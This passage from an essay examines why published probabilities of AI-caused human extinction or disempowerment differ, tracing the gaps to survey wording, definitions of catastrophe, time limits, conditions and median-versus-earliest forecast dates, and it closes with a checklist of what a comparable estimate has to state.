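He asked readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit, and wrote that he might say 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next. The difference between his estimates of 20 and 22 percent is therefore meaningless, but the difference between 11 and 46 percent is too large to explain by day-to-day variation in his answers.

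Other people's estimates change with the definition in the same way. A participant in the forum discussion *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* gives a P(doom) in the single digits if "doom" means that AIs suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone, and a higher one if it means extinction or disempowerment from any cause.

### What surveys ask

The wording of a survey question affects the answers, even when hundreds of people are given the same wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Three groups each answered a different version of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

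| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high. Each question went to a different group, so no researcher had to be inconsistent. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

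Round numbers probably exaggerate the effect. People tend to answer 1, 5 or 10 percent and seldom 7, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when the share who say 10 or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. The means differ by only about a fifth.

The same caution applies to the next survey in the series, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median of 10 percent for the general question, up from 5. The median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Across all three wordings, 51 percent of the researchers gave at least 10 percent, so the median only just reached 10 percent.

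The time limit did not change the median answer, which was 5 percent with or without it. In the discussion under *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a reader attributed part of the gap between the 2023 answers to the phrase "within 100 years", but found it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away. If most researchers share that doubt, it would explain why the median did not change.

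None of the three questions is about extinction alone. But according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines about the 2023 survey all said that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Some of that 5 percent must be for futures in which people survive but are disempowered, and we can't work out how much from the survey.

Researchers also disagree more than a median shows. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90 percent of answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0 to 70 percent. The results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put an adapted version of the researchers' question to the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median answer was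 in the 40 to 60 percent range. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years after the researchers' survey. Any of these differences could have raised the figure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

Even the researchers are not a neutral sample. About one in ten of those invited to the 2024 survey replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because the organisers found names in academic publications and those companies now publish less. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. But even with a perfect sample, readers would still be unsure what an average respondent meant by "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

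Portfolio also mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. This is consistent with the 10 percent median, because a person can think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry more about deepfakes, especially if the disaster seems far off.

### Catastrophe or extinction

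In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 10 percent of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
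|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Changing the definition from catastrophe to extinction divides the superforecasters' probability by nearly six and the experts' by four. The two groups are also far apart on either definition, roughly tenfold according to Kauk. The superforecasters' 2.13 percent for catastrophe is close to the experts' 3 percent for extinction, so a reader who compared those figures without reading the definitions would think the groups nearly agreed.

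The tournament's threshold for extinction is a version of the second bar, a population too small to recover. RAND's hypothetical disease leaves 800,000 survivors, so it would count only as a catastrophe.

Other studies use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, and gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The experts thought that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing such an outcome within five years if business continued as usual.

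That figure is similar to the 12 percent from the tournament's AI experts. But the tournament required about 800 million deaths, 800 times as many as the later study, and covered the period until 2100. Hurricane Katrina, at Carlsmith's figure of $160 billion, would have met the later study's financial threshold for a catastrophe. The summary "Experts see more than a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe" would be accurate for both studies but would give readers almost no information.

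The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in late spring 2026 about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article reports this under the question of whether AI will kill us all. Bloomberg's answer was "probably not", though it called the odds worryingly high. The probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity is only an upper limit on the probability that it kills everyone.

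### By when, and on what condition?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this as the chance of human extinction. The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported it as the chance that AI "could" kill all humans in that time. Taken literally, the second version is the chance that AI will become able to kill all humans, which may be much higher than the chance that it will do so. Hubinger presumably meant the chance that it will do so, since he was supporting a colleague's warning that people might die, but his wording is ambiguous.

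The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article also changed the time limit from "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cuts ten years to about four. It attributed the estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers in general, although Hubinger gave it as a personal view. He later added that the risk from today's models remained low. This is compatible with his 10 percent estimate, which is about systems that don't exist yet.

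*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets two higher estimates beside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent and gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, provided that there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It would be a mistake to conclude that Irving is five times as worried as Hubinger. If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10 percent per decade and stayed constant, the chance of extinction between 2026 and 2100 would be

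1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%.

The risk may not stay constant, because much of it could fall in the few years when AI first becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. But the calculation shows that 10 and 50 percent can describe the same level of risk over different periods.

Williams's figure depends on a condition that may not come true. Suppose the risk is 70 percent without regulation and 5 percent with it (the 5 percent is invented). If there is a 90 percent chance of regulation, the overall risk is

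0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 70% = 11.5%.

If regulation is only 50 percent likely, the probability is 37.5 percent. A newspaper that prints the 70 percent without the condition omits the policy that Williams was in effect recommending.

### The earliest date and the median date

Forecasts of dates have a similar problem. A single forecast year is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Turchin (2021) argues in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* that safety planning needs an earlier year than the median. Engineers who look after a bridge, for example, want to know the earliest date on which it could plausibly collapse, not the average date.

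The paper is a new version of his earlier article on dangerous AI. He left concrete dates out of that article because reviewers feared that they might encourage governments to pursue AI, and restored them once governments were doing so anyway. He defines the earliest arrival as the year by which the probability reaches 10 percent, and concludes that for dangerous AI this year falls before 2030. That leaves a 90 percent chance that dangerous AI will not have arrived by that year.

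A 2016 survey led by Grace gave a median date of 2061 for human-level AI, according to Portfolio. Turchin read the early years of the forecast as nearly a straight line, with the probability growing by about 1.25 percentage points a year from 2018. On that line, it reaches 5 percent in 2022 and 10 percent in 2026. The 10 percent and 50 percent dates were therefore 35 years apart, though both came from the same answers.

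The median date fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. These dates are for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. In the 2024 survey, the median date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify, and the organisers aren't sure what explains it.

| Forecast | Date |
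|---|---|
| Turchin's 10 percent date for dangerous AI | Before 2030 |
| 2024 survey, median for all tasks | 2042 |
| 2024 survey, median for all occupations | 2098 |

The rows describe different machines, and none is necessarily an AI that could kill all humans. Still, a government that accepted Turchin's figure but planned for 2042 would run a 10 percent risk of being at least 12 years late.

An early date also behaves oddly as time passes. Suppose the straight line was right, that it continues, and that human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2026. Ten of the 100 percentage points have then gone, and 90 remain. The next 5 percent of what remains is 4.5 points, which takes

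4.5 / 1.25 = 3.6 years.

The 5 percent date has moved from 2022 to about 2030, and the median only from 2058 to 2062, with no new information except that nothing happened. A correct forecast would shift in the same way, though people may mock a forecaster whose earliest date keeps receding. Turchin wrote in 2021 that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had clearly failed.

His case for early dates is strongest for precautions that do little harm if they turn out to be premature, such as a plan for shutting down a data centre, and weaker for drastic ones. His straight line gave a chance of about 0.003 percent that human-level AI would arrive the next day, and he accepted that nothing useful could be done about that. He thought that rushed attempts to ban AI would probably fail and would harm slower, more promising work. He therefore proposed that a risk should set the timetable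 only if its probability was at least 5 percent.

The comparison with bridges is also limited, because engineers can estimate the chance of an early collapse from records of bridges that stood and bridges that fell, and nobody has comparable records for AI. The first few percent of a survey's curve may reflect little more than people's reluctance to write zero. Turchin thought it arbitrary to dismiss those answers as noise, which is fair, but reading a precise year from them would be equally arbitrary.

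### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "just making a wild guess". The estimates Axios collected vary widely, which supports his view. Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one. Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is for "a catastrophic outcome", which may not be the event Yampolskiy or LeCun had in mind.

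Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has a more basic objection. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she argues that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and that otherwise it resembles a religious one. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2036 does look impossible to disprove, because survival would be consistent with it and extinction would leave nobody to check it.

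Agreement among many estimates doesn't solve this, because people copy one another. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 percent, with a far narrower spread than the researchers' answers. About 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably echoing human writing. If people now ask a chatbot for the odds and repeat its answer, the figure will seem better established even though there is no new evidence for it. Human experts may have a milder form of the same problem. Carlsmith noted that he discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom worried about it.

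Dividing the problem into more premises can also lower the answer. A forecaster unwilling to go above 80 percent for any premise can reach at most 0.8³ ≈ 51 percent with three premises, and 0.8⁶ ≈ 26 percent with six. Carlsmith was aware of this and restated his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gave about 5 percent. But this was a weak check because, as he admitted, he was used to his first answer by then.

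He gave numbers anyway, because he thought vague phrases were worse. "Significant risk" can mean 1 percent to the writer and 40 percent to the reader. In September 2026, for example, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). That sounds more alarming than his figures from 2023, but without a number nobody can tell whether his estimate has changed, or by how much.

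Carlsmith also argues that people bet on the future whether or not they write down the odds. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were small or beyond its influence, and that judgement is no easier to test than Hubinger's.

Khlaaf's objection is strongest against a single number for a single event. Forecasters who answer hundreds of questions build up a record that others can check, since about 10 percent of the events they give a 10 percent chance should happen. The Forecasting Research Institute asks concrete questions about AI and measures people's accuracy over time. A good record on next year's AI is only limited evidence of accuracy about extinction, a much stranger event. But forecasters can also break the extinction claim into parts that can be checked later, such as when robots will first run a power station without people. If these developments keep failing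 to happen, forecasters should lower the 10 percent estimate for extinction.

Some decisions don't need a precise figure. Suppose a safety measure would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. It would save 80 million lives on average if the risk is 10 percent, and about 3 million if the risk is 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' median. A cheap measure is worth taking in either case, even though the estimates differ by a factor of 26. However, the measure would still save 800 lives on average if the risk were one in a million, so the same arithmetic could be used to justify some action against almost any imaginable disaster. It also isn't enough to decide whether to stop AI development altogether. That would mean giving up large benefits, so the answer might depend on whether the risk is 10 percent or 0.38 percent.

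The published figures show that many informed people don't regard the risk as negligible, but they are too rough to use for setting the level of a tax or the length of a pause.

### What an estimate has to state

For two estimates to be comparable, each has to specify:

- **The outcome.** It should say whether any survivors are allowed, and whether disempowerment counts.
- **The event.** It may be the first ability or the first deed.
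- **The cause.** The figure may cover loss of control alone, or also people who use AI to kill.
- **The period.** "Within ten years" needs a starting point, which could be today or the arrival of powerful AI.
- **The conditions.** If the figure assumes no regulation, or that a certain kind of AI exists, the assumption belongs next to the number.
- **The bar for ability.** A date for the first capable AI needs a minimum chance of success and a set of circumstances.
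- **The point on the curve.** A year could be the 10 percent date or the median.
- **The range.** A best guess of 5 percent that could reasonably be 1 or 40 should come with both of those numbers.
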